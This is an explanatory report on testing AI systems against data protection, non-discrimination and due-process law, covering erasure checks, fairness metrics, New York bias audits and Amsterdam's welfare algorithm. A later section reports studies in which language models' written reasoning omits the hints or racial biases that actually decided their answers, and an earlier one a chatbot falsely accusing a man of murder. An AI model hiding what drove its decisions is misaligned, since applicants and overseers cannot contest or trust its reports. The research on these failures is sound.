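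Whether a model contains personal data also affects what happens if its developer trained it unlawfully. Hamburg considers that a developer's violation does not make it unlawful to use the model. The EDPB agrees only if the model is anonymous and using it involves no personal data from the training. If personal data remain, it says authorities should consider whether a company that deploys someone else's model appropriately checked how the developer obtained the data. The letting agency could ask for the sources of the training data and search for rulings against the developer. Extraction tests would not show whether the developer had a legal basis.

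The right of access depends even more on records. If a tenant asks the chatbot what it knows about her, it may invent something or leave out information in the agency's files. According to *CNIL's Recommendations on AI and the GDPR*, a controller that does not need to identify individuals may not have to keep their data, but it must document the sources of its training data well enough for people to exercise their rights. A tester can submit a trial access request and compare the reply with the agency's records.

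### Has the model forgotten?

If a tenant asks for erasure, the agency can delete her emails from its database, but this does not change a model it has already trained on them. The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model from scratch without her emails. Because this is expensive for large models, researchers have developed "unlearning" methods, which adjust the existing model to try to remove the influence of particular data. Ideally, a tester would compare the adjusted model with one retrained without the data. If that is too expensive, the tester has to look for traces of the data in the adjusted model.

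The simplest check is to ask the chatbot for the tenant's address. If it refuses, the agency may only have added a filter that blocks questions containing her name. The EDPB notes that such output measures may make it harder to obtain data through queries without reducing the risk that someone with direct access to the model could extract it. It would be better to rephrase the question as well, for example by describing her flat without naming her, and to examine the model without the filter.

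According to PPC Land's *CNIL finalizes recommendations for AI system development under GDPR*, CNIL prefers to stop a system from producing personal data with general rules rather than a blacklist of people who have exercised their rights. With a blacklist, the agency would have to keep the tenant's name in order to block it, and the filter might also block answers about someone else with the same name. General rules avoid these problems but, like a blacklist, they leave the model's parameters unchanged.

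Extraction and membership tests are poor proof of erasure, even without a filter. Cooper and colleagues designed their test to avoid falsely claiming that a model had memorised something, but it doesn't measure how often it misses real memorisation. To verify erasure, a tester needs assurance that the test would have found the data if they were still there.

The agency could get some of that assurance by running the test before and after removal. Suppose the test detects 80 of 100 tenants' emails in the original model and only two after unlearning. That is reasonable evidence that the method had an effect on those 80. If the test had originally detected only three, a fall to two would be almost no evidence of an effect. Even in the first case, the test provides little evidence about the 20 emails it missed at the start, and the method may have worked less well on unusual emails, which models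 are more likely to memorise.

Removing a tenant's original email may not remove her complaint, because copies may survive in a colleague's reply or a forwarded message. Cooper and colleagues treat near-duplicates as part of the training data for this reason. The agency should search for the information as well as the email address before it retrains the model, and then test several versions of the text.

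### When a model invents facts about someone

Extraction tests detect true information from the training data, but false information may harm people more. In March 2025, the privacy campaign group noyb filed a complaint with the Norwegian data protection authority on behalf of a man after ChatGPT falsely claimed he had murdered two of his children. The answer mixed the invented crime with real details about his family and home town. A 2024 noyb complaint concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong.

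If a model falsely says that a real person committed a crime, an extraction test could miss the error because the claim is not in the training data. The output can still breach the accuracy principle, since a false statement about an identifiable person can be personal data. The EDPB recognises that models can produce inaccurate personal data through statistical inference. Under Hamburg's position, people can still complain, because they can ask for the correction or erasure of personal data in a system's output.

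Accuracy is fairly easy to test when the facts are known. The letting agency could ask its chatbot about 500 tenants who agree to take part and compare the answers with its files. The sample should include tenants with common names, whom the chatbot may confuse with others, and tenants it has little information about, to see whether its answers state that the information is missing or make something up. A warning that the chatbot can make mistakes would not change the number of false statements, though it might affect how much readers trust them.

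High average accuracy does not settle an individual complaint, because a system that answers correctly about 99.9% of a million people still gives false answers about a thousand. Article 5 of the GDPR requires controllers to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data without delay, taking account of the purpose of the processing. After a complaint, the tester should therefore ask the original question many times, in different wordings and languages, and check whether the false claim returns. If the system now refuses to discuss the complainant at all, it no longer repeats the false claim, but it also withholds any true information it could have given.

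### Sharing information in the wrong place

An assistant can violate purpose limitation even if everything it says is true and it has legitimate access to the data. Suppose a tenant tells the agency that she is pregnant when she asks for an urgent heating repair. A month later, an employee asks an AI assistant to write the tenant a reference for a new landlord. The assistant needs her payment history, but it should not mention the pregnancy.

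Tests of this kind draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of "contextual integrity", which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which it was shared. A test scenario specifies whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what it concerns and on what terms it was shared. The tester then gives the assistant a realistic task and checks which information it includes in its response. Changing only the recipient can show whether the assistant takes the setting into account. For example, the fact that a vulnerable person lives in the flat may be relevant to the heating engineer but not to the new landlord.

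The score has to cover usefulness as well as leaks, because an assistant could avoid every leak by writing nothing. Suppose one model mentions the pregnancy in 8 of 100 references and includes the payment history in 95, while another mentions the pregnancy in 1 but includes the payment history in only 40. The second model leaks less, but employees may stop using it or add the missing details themselves. Small leak rates also add up. If each letter has an independent 2% chance of revealing something inappropriate, the chance of at least one leak in 20 letters is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%.

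The main legal weakness of these tests is their answer key. Purpose limitation depends on the purposes the controller specified and on whether any further use is compatible with them, but researchers may base the key on which disclosures people find appropriate. The EDPB expects developers to describe the type of model, its expected functions and what they already know about its intended use. A tester could write the scenarios from that description, and a lawyer could decide which disclosures it covers. If the agency's stated purpose is only "to improve our services", the lawyer may be unable to tell whether that includes writing references, and the agency would have to clarify its description before anyone could score the assistant.

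## Can a fairness metric show that a system discriminates unlawfully?

A fairness metric is a number that compares how a system treats different groups, such as women's acceptance rate divided by men's. A large gap can help prove unlawful discrimination but is seldom enough on its own. European and American courts also consider whether the groups are comparable and whether the organisation has a good enough reason for the rule that produces the gap.

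A claimant may not need statistics to prove direct discrimination. If a program deducts points from women because they are women, the rule itself is the evidence. Metrics matter most for indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, because the claimant has to compare groups.

### The steps of a claim

*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) explains that a claimant under EU law must show that a harm has occurred or is likely, that it significantly affects a protected group, and that it is disproportionate compared with the effect on others in a similar situation. The burden of proof then shifts to the other side, which can try to justify the challenged rule. The rule must pursue a legitimate aim, and there must be no less harmful way to achieve it (Koutsoviti Koumeri, Legast and colleagues, 2023, *Compatibility of Fairness Metrics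 with EU Non-Discrimination Laws*).

Claims against American employers under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 follow a similar order. The Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law, describes it in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

| Step | EU law | US law (Title VII) | What a number can show |
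|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | People in a similar situation whom the rule could affect | People subject to a particular employment practice | The results for each group, once someone has chosen the groups |
| Disadvantage | The rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage | The practice causes a disparate impact by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin | The size of the gap, and whether chance could explain it |
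| Justification | A legitimate aim and proportionate means | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | How well the rule predicts performance in the job |
| Less harmful alternative | Part of the proportionality test | The employer refuses an equally effective practice with less impact | The accuracy and the gap for each alternative |

Software makes it easier to test whether an employer could have used a less discriminatory method. An employer cannot easily rerun its hiring process with different recruiters, but a developer can train fifty versions of a CV-sorting program and compare them. If a version that ignores employment gaps predicts performance just as well and accepts more women, the employer will struggle to defend the original.

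The comparison group is harder to define. In *Allonby*, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the contested rule determines who belongs in the comparison. That works for a factory with one set of applicants. For a job that Amazon advertises online, Wachter and colleagues note, the comparison could include people all over the world, everyone who applied, or only applicants with the minimum qualifications. Each choice could produce a different ratio for the same system. The US Supreme Court faced a related problem in *Wards Cove* (1989), where workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that cannery staff were mostly nonwhite and other staff mostly white. The Court required them to identify the specific hiring practice that caused the difference.

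EU equality directives do not cover every disparity that a metric can measure. They forbid discrimination by ethnic origin in employment, welfare, education, and goods and services, but they forbid discrimination by age, religion, disability or sexual orientation only at work. A letting agency's program that rejects older tenants therefore falls outside the directives, however large the disparity, although many member states go further in their own law. A disadvantage that affects a combined group, such as women over 50, is also difficult to challenge under EU law, even when a metric reveals it. In *Parris* (2016), the Court of Justice refused to find discrimination based on a combination of age and sexual orientation when the claimant had not established discrimination on either ground alone.

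### Disparate impact in the United States

American disparate-impact law began with *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971. The company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that Title VII prohibited them even without discriminatory intent. Congress accepted that reading when it amended the statute in 1991.

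The US federal government now opposes disparate-impact liability. Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 makes it US policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Federal Register, 2025). In September 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its investigators to close all pending charges based on disparate impact, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2025). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money. The Interior Department later did the same, according to the National Law Review, as did the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) in June 2026.

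The Office of Legal Counsel went further on 9 June 2026, concluding that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects regardless of the employer's likely intent. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks are presumed to be job-related. The person suing must prove that the practice itself caused the unequal effect and that an equally effective alternative exists.

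The opinion did not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law and that employers can still be liable. A rejected applicant can therefore still use a bad ratio in a private lawsuit, although the ratio is much less likely to prompt a federal investigation than it was in 2024.

The best-known American threshold, the four-fifths rule, may also lose its official status. Under this rule, set out in the 1978 Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's as evidence of adverse impact. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC sent the White House a proposal for review that would rescind the guidelines. National Law Review reports that the agency's agenda projected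 final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027.

Correcting a low ratio can create another legal problem. New Haven threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had outperformed the others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that discarding the results was discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that keeping them would have made it liable. An employer that adjusts its software's scores by race until the ratio reaches 0.8 runs a similar risk. Looking for a better way to predict job performance is safer.

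### What the metrics measure

| Metric | What it requires or calculates |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | The system accepts the same share of each group |
| Four-fifths ratio | The lower acceptance rate divided by the higher; below 0.8 is a warning |
| Equal error rates | The system wrongly rejects the same share of qualified people in each group, and wrongly accepts the same share of unqualified people |
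| Equal predictive value | The same share of accepted people in each group are in fact qualified |
| Conditional demographic disparity | A group's share of rejections minus its share of acceptances, among people who are alike in some relevant respect |

The four-fifths ratio, which the EEOC has called "merely a rule of thumb", ignores the number of people involved. If an employer accepts three of ten women and five of ten men, the ratio is 0.6, below the 0.8 threshold, but accepting two more women would have closed the gap. If it accepts 45,000 of 100,000 women and 50,000 of 100,000 men, the ratio passes at 0.9, although chance almost certainly cannot explain the difference.

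A system usually cannot satisfy all these metrics when the groups differ in base rate, the share of people who are qualified. In the following example, a hiring tool accepts 80% of qualified applicants and 10% of unqualified ones in both groups, so its error rates are the same for each group.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 500 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants accepted | 400 | 160 |
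| Unqualified applicants accepted | 50 | 80 |
| Acceptance rate | 45% | 24% |
| Share of accepted applicants who are qualified | 89% | 67% |

The four-fifths ratio is 0.53, and the predictive values differ by 22 points. Better programming would not remove the conflict. If p is the base rate, T the share of qualified applicants accepted and F the share of unqualified applicants accepted, then

acceptance rate = F + p(T − F)

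predictive value = pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

If T and F are the same for both groups but p differs, the acceptance rates must differ unless T equals F, which would make the tool useless because it would accept qualified and unqualified people equally often. The predictive values must also differ unless the tool never accepts an unqualified applicant. Even a perfect tool, with T at 100% and F at zero, would accept 50% of group X and 20% of group Y and so fail the four-fifths test.

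A developer can almost always find one metric that makes a system look unfair and another that makes it look fair. The choice between them depends on what the law protects in the particular case and on whether the records of who was "qualified" are free of bias.

### One set of decisions, two conclusions

Conditional demographic disparity can remove a large gap from the same set of decisions. Suppose two departments use a program to accept applicants.

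| | Women accepted | Men accepted | Women's share of rejections | Women's share of acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 320 of 400 (80%) | 20% | 20% |
| Department B | 80 of 400 (20%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 80% | 80% |
| Both | 160 of 500 (32%) | 340 of 500 (68%) | 68% | 32% |

Overall, the ratio is 0.47, far below four-fifths. Women receive 68% of the rejections and 32% of the acceptances, a disparity of 36 percentage points. Within each department, women and men have the same chance of acceptance, so the disparity is zero. The overall gap arises because most women applied to the department that rejects most of its applicants.

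Both calculations are correct. Which one matters depends on whether the law allows the employer to compare applicants only within departments. If applicants freely chose where to apply, and the departments have different numbers of places for reasons unrelated to sex, the employer has a good argument for comparing them that way. If recruiters steered women towards department B, the within-department figures do not show the harm. A claimant could also challenge the allocation of places rather than the program, asking why the department that attracts women has room for only one applicant in five. Under Title VII, she would have to identify that allocation as the practice that caused the gap.

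Some variables are clearly unsuitable for this adjustment. Adjusting for the criterion used in a contested rule hides any indirect discrimination that the rule causes. For example, Lufthansa once hired only pilots taller than 1.65 metres, a policy that a German court considered in 2016. Women and men above that height might have had identical chances of being hired, while shorter applicants had none. A metric that conditioned on height would then show no disparity, even though the height rule put women at a disadvantage.

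### Why Wachter and colleagues say fairness cannot be automated

Wachter and colleagues argue that EU judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how serious a disadvantage is and which evidence counts, taking account of the harm and of local history. They argue that the legislature intended this, and they call the approach "contextual equality". Courts have set few fixed thresholds and do not use statistics consistently. A program that applies one metric and one cut-off to every case would transfer these decisions from judges to software developers.

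The paper's second argument, unlike its first, supports using a standard metric. People have traditionally noticed discrimination because it looked or felt wrong, as when an employer made a hostile remark or published an odd rule. Someone has no such sign when an algorithm does not show her a job advertisement. Leaving everything to context would also let a company choose whichever metric makes its system look best. The paper therefore proposes conditional demographic disparity as standard evidence in every case, because it matches the comparison that the Court of Justice has treated as its "gold standard". Judges would still decide what the figure means.

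The proposal seems right about the verdict, but it limits companies' discretion less than it appears to. Someone still has to choose the conditioning variables, and in the two-department example that choice changed the result from 36 points to zero. Companies should at least report the unadjusted figure next to the adjusted one and explain each variable, so that a claimant can contest the adjustment.

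In *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell examined which fairness metrics suit EU non-discrimination law. They criticised metrics that compare a system's predictions with past outcomes, including equal error rates. If managers underrated women for years, a program that copies their ratings equally accurately for both sexes satisfies such a metric and continues the injustice. They considered demographic parity and conditional demographic disparity a better fit because the law aims to reduce existing inequality. However, these metrics don't measure whether the system selects people who can do the job, which an employer needs to show to justify a gap between groups.

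Koutsoviti Koumeri and colleagues tested the idea on three standard datasets about criminal defendants, incomes and law students. They trained programs with and without a constraint that pushed them towards demographic parity, then used conditional demographic disparity to help interpret the results. The constraint performed differently on each dataset. They concluded that AI-assisted decisions can be fair in the legal sense, depending on the case and the justification offered. All three datasets describe Americans, so the experiment shows how the metrics behave but not how a European court would respond to a real claim.

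### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City has required employers to calculate a fairness metric since July 2023. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) allows an employer to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

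The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get an impact ratio. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group scoring above the median. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.4 and still comply. The law also leaves out age, disability and pregnancy.

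Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 with audit reports and 13 with notices. For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These audits covered about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report.

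An employer that publishes no audit may still be complying with the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that treats the software's score as one factor among several may decide that it needs no audit, and outsiders cannot check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that the absence of a report could indicate a breach, an exempt tool or no tool at all.

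Published audit results look better when counted by ratio than by audit. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of audits. These findings are compatible because each audit reports many ratios. If every audit contained 20 independent ratios, each with a 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some low ratios may therefore be chance results in small groups. In the larger study, every low ratio involved race or a combination of race and sex, not sex alone.

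The metric for scoring tools can also fail to show a disparity in whom an employer selects. If a tool scores 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and half of each group scores above the median, the published impact ratio is 1. But if the employer interviews only the top 100 and 80 of them are men, the interview rates are 8% for men and 2% for women, a ratio of 0.25.

Gerchick and colleagues found further problems with the data. The law lets auditors pool records from several employers, so a company can publish an audit that contains little or no data about its own hiring. Auditors may use test data when there are too few real records, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator, so its results reveal nothing about the tool. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing.

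To see how much the missing information could matter, the researchers calculated the highest and lowest possible rate for each group. If x applicants have no recorded sex, the true selection rate for women lies between

(women selected) / (women who applied + x) and (women selected + x) / (women who applied + x)

If 40 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men are selected, the impact ratio is 0.8. If another 30 applicants did not state their sex, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.62 to 1.08. Across the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. This worst-case figure assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group. When the researchers assumed instead that the unknown applicants resembled the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

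The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had examined 32 companies' audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems. They also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% never reached the right department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Fines under the law can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they apply to missing or defective audits, not to discriminatory results.

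### Changing the name on a CV

A name-swap test sends a model the same CV under different names, such as one more common among white Americans and one more common among Black Americans. Because nothing else changes, the comparison-group problem largely disappears. If the name changes the decision, that is evidence of something close to direct discrimination, although a name may also suggest age or social class.

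Studies of language models have found biases in different directions. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024), Wilson and Caliskan used models that match texts by meaning to rank more than 500 CVs against job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and female-associated names in only 11.1%. These percentages do not measure how large the differences were.

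In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) had five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 CVs for entry-level jobs. The models scored women higher than equally qualified men, but scored Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

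Realistic details can change the result again. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, confirmed that a simple instruction not to discriminate can remove bias in a test without such details. They then added a company name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, as a real employer might. With these additions, the models favoured Black over white candidates and women over men, and interview rates differed by up to 12%. The bias also appeared when the CV omitted the name but mentioned a college that suggested the candidate's race, and the models' written reasoning showed no sign of it.

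An employer should therefore run the test with its own instructions, job descriptions and cut-off, and repeat it when the supplier changes the model. All three studies used models from 2025 or earlier, so the biases of current models may differ in size or direction.

Even a perfect result would leave indirect discrimination untested. A program that marks down career breaks treats Emily and Michael identically, but it may still reject far more women. To detect this, the tester needs the results for real applicants, or at least for CVs that differ in the ways real ones do.

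### Amsterdam's welfare algorithm

Amsterdam's Smart Check system was meant to select applications for social assistance that needed further investigation. The city tested it more thoroughly than most public bodies test their systems, but still could not make it fair enough to use. According to the City of Amsterdam's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, Smart Check learned from historical data and used 15 pieces of information, and an employee examined the applications it selected. The city also analysed it for bias by characteristics such as age, country of birth and nationality.

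Other authorities had done much less. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports (*Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*) that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups. France's family benefits agency said it had never audited its model for bias.

Amsterdam revised the system after its first tests revealed bias. The city then piloted it on live applications, where some biases remained, including one against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The Pulitzer Center reports that the city concluded the system was neither fair nor effective enough and abandoned it.

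The metrics were useful here because they gave the city a reason to stop. They did not establish that Smart Check broke the law, and the city never had to defend the gap in court. If it had, the finding about effectiveness might have mattered as much as the bias, because a city can hardly argue that a system is necessary to detect errors if the system does not detect them well.

The case also shows why tests on old records are not enough. Applicants change, and so do the staff who act on the program's suggestions. Error rates are especially hard to measure in fraud detection, since a city usually learns whether an application contained errors only by investigating it. If staff investigate only the applications the program selects, nobody knows how many of the others contained errors. Investigating a random sample of the remaining applications would let the city estimate that number, but it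 would also subject more innocent people to an investigation.

### Testing for bias requires sensitive data

An employer cannot compare acceptance rates by ethnicity without knowing its applicants' ethnicity. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data about ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not on the list, so discrimination on those grounds is easier to test for. The law therefore makes some of the discrimination it forbids difficult to detect, yet public bodies may have to look for it. In *Bridges* (2020), the English Court of Appeal faulted a police force for not checking its facial recognition software for bias.

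The workarounds all have drawbacks. An employer can ask applicants to volunteer the information, but those who expect discrimination may be the least willing to answer, and New York's audits show how much missing answers can change a ratio. The employer can instead guess ethnicity from surnames and postcodes, but the guesses will often be wrong. The guesses may also count as sensitive data, since the Court of Justice has extended Article 9 to information that reveals a sensitive characteristic indirectly. Name-swap tests need no information about real applicants, but they miss most indirect discrimination.

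The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, provides a limited exception in Article 10(5). Providers of high-risk systems may process sensitive data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would be inadequate. The provider must restrict access to the data, protect them with measures such as replacing names with codes, keep them from third parties and record why it needed them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

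That version left out the employers and public bodies that deploy the systems, although they hold the records of real decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed moving the exception to a new Article 4a and extending it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The proposal was part of the package that became the Digital Omnibus on AI, so anyone planning such a test should work from the amended Act, not the 2024 text.

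The exception lets an organisation collect the data but does not oblige applicants to supply them. The deletion rule also makes results harder to verify. If a provider reports an impact ratio of 0.93 and then erases the ethnicity data, an authority that receives a complaint a year later cannot recalculate the figure. The provider could keep the anonymous totals for each group, the program's version number and the code for the calculation, but for very small groups even a total may identify someone. If only one Roma person applied and the table shows no Roma acceptances, anyone who knows that she applied can tell that she was not accepted.

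## Can due process be tested?

A system can treat every group equally and still leave someone it wrongly refuses unable to find out what happened or get the decision corrected. Due process exists to prevent this. A tester can divide due process into five parts: notice, reasons, consistency, human review and effective challenge. A tester can learn something about reasons and consistency by running the model. The other parts depend mostly on the letters, staff and appeal procedures around the model, so a test has to include those too.

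### The law behind each part

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Other articles require it to disclose the automated decision-making and provide "meaningful information about the logic involved".

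The word "solely" could have left a large gap in Article 22. A credit agency might argue that it only calculates scores and that the bank makes the decisions. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a case about a German credit agency, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The European Commission has since proposed to rewrite Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft discussed by member states dropped the proposed rewrite.

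Article 86 of the EU AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. It covers most high-risk uses in Annex III and applies even if a person makes the final decision. Article 86 was originally due to take effect in August 2026. It is in a different chapter from the Annex III rules that the EU postponed to December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can rely on it before then.

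In the United States, the Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from taking life, liberty or property without due process. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017), in a case about teachers in Houston, summarises the main rules. A person must have a chance to be heard "at a meaningful time and in a meaningful manner". Courts decide how much procedure that takes by following *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) and considering, among other things, the risk of a wrongful loss and the probable value of further safeguards. Tests can help estimate both, because an error rate is evidence of the risk and the share of errors a safeguard corrects is evidence of its value.

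| Part | Main legal source | Candidate test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | GDPR Articles 13 to 15; Fourteenth Amendment | Compare the list of decisions with the notices that arrived, and ask recipients what they understood |
| Reasons | GDPR Article 15; AI Act Article 86; Fourteenth Amendment | Change the stated factor and see whether the outcome changes |
| Consistency | No direct rule, but relevant to the risk of error | Run the same file many times and count how often the outcomes agree |
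| Human review | GDPR Article 22; AI Act Article 14 | Give reviewers a mixture of right and wrong recommendations |
| Effective challenge | GDPR Article 22; Fourteenth Amendment | Challenge decisions known to be wrong and count the corrections |

Notice is the simplest part to test. A rule such as Canada's can require a notice in every service channel, but a tester still has to check whether people receive it while they have time to act. Asking a sample of recipients what the office decided, why, and how long they have to appeal would reveal notices that arrive on time but that people don't understand.

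### Did the stated reason cause the decision?

A phone company refused an Austrian woman a mobile contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had rated her as not creditworthy. The credit agency explained that it had given certain facts about her equal weight, but the score it disclosed indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment used to refuse her.

Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's ruling in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). The Court held that people can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A complex formula is not enough, nor is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the woman how far different personal data would have changed the result.

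An explanation has to be both understandable and true. A tester can check whether people understand it by showing it to them and asking what the system would do if a particular fact were different. The tester can then change that fact and run the system to check whether the explanation is true.

Suppose a city's housing benefit system refuses an applicant, and the stated reason is that her savings are too high. The tester lowers the savings in a copy of her file, changes nothing else and runs the system again. If it now approves her, the savings made a difference. If it still refuses her, the stated reason may be false, or a second ground, such as a missing document, may have been enough for a refusal. When the system gives several reasons, the tester should also change the file so that none of them applies. If the system still refuses her, the refusal must rest on something the explanation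 left out.

The tester can also change a fact that the explanation does not mention, such as nationality. If the outcome changes, the explanation has omitted an influence. The tester needs to run each version of the file several times, because some models give different answers to identical questions. The file also has to remain believable. An applicant with €500 in savings and €2,000 a year in interest might be refused because of the contradiction.

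### Do models disclose what influenced them?

When language models explain an answer, they often leave out the factor that decided it. Most of the evidence concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before answering. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an early experiment in which researchers biased GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 by reordering answer options. The models often picked the option that the bias favoured, but their explanations never mentioned the order. When the bias led them to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

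Later experiments often insert a hint, such as a suggested answer, and examine the cases where it changes the model's choice. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2025) counts the reasoning as faithful only if it names the bias as a relevant factor. A model that mentions the bias and then dismisses it fails the test. The study also found cases where the reasoning correctly supported one answer but the model gave another. A benefits office could catch this error by comparing the reasons with the decision, as the Austrian customer could.

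*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that two reasoning models from early 2025 seldom disclosed such influences in earlier tests. Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed them in as few as 25% of cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in as few as 39%. Young then tested models that anyone can download. A keyword search found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' written reasoning but only about 28.6% of their final answers. Keyword searches are crude, since a model can mention a hint without admitting that it followed it. But the gap is large, and an applicant would normally see only the final answer.

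*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested models on loan approval, a task closer to a legal decision. It looked for characteristics that changed a model's decisions but that the model rarely mentioned. It found three in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and three in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, including race or ethnicity in both. The paper suggests that models may report an obvious hint in the prompt more readily than a bias absorbed in training. If so, tests with hints could make explanations look more reliable than they would be in a real loan decision.

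Checking a model's reasoning for signs of prejudice is also unreliable. *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?* (Rajwal, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured 11 kinds of bias in five models and found that the correlation between bias in the reasoning and bias in the output was below 0.6 in most cases.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be faithful. Other measures of faithfulness often classed the same reasoning as faithful, and models mentioned the hint more often when they had more room to write. The hint could also influence the answer through the written reasoning without being named there. This is a good argument against dismissing chains of thought as decoration. It helps an applicant less, because she cannot contest the influence of her nationality if nobody tells her about it.

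An organisation could run the altered files first and base its explanation on the results rather than on the model's account of itself. For example, it could tell the applicant that the system would have approved her if her savings had been below €10,000. The Court suggested something close to this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

### The same file, ten times

Self-consistency measures how often a system reaches the same outcome on the same case. If n runs produce one outcome a times and the other b times, then

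self-consistency = 1 − 2ab / (n(n − 1))

Self-consistency is the share of all pairs of runs that agree. Suppose the housing benefit system approves an application in seven runs and refuses it in three. Ten runs form 45 pairs, of which 7 × 3 = 21 disagree and 24 agree, so the self-consistency is 24/45, or 0.53. Ten identical outcomes would give 1, and a split of five to five would give 0.44, the minimum for ten runs. With many runs, the minimum approaches 0.5.

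Ten runs give only a rough estimate. With seven approvals in ten, a 95% confidence interval for the true approval rate runs from about 35% to 93%, so the system could be approving this applicant about half the time or fairly consistently. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, recommends comparing runs under different configurations with repeated runs of an unchanged one, all in the same period and on a fixed version of the model. Otherwise, a tester may mistake a supplier's update for random variation.

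Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced the formula in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* to answer a different question. They trained many models on different samples of the same data and checked whether the models agreed about each person. In one experiment, they used the COMPAS dataset to train 101 models to predict whether American defendants would reoffend. About half of the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7. For nearly a quarter, it was about 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which sample the developer used. The average differences in error rates between racial groups were fairly small, so a fairness audit could easily have missed this inconsistency.

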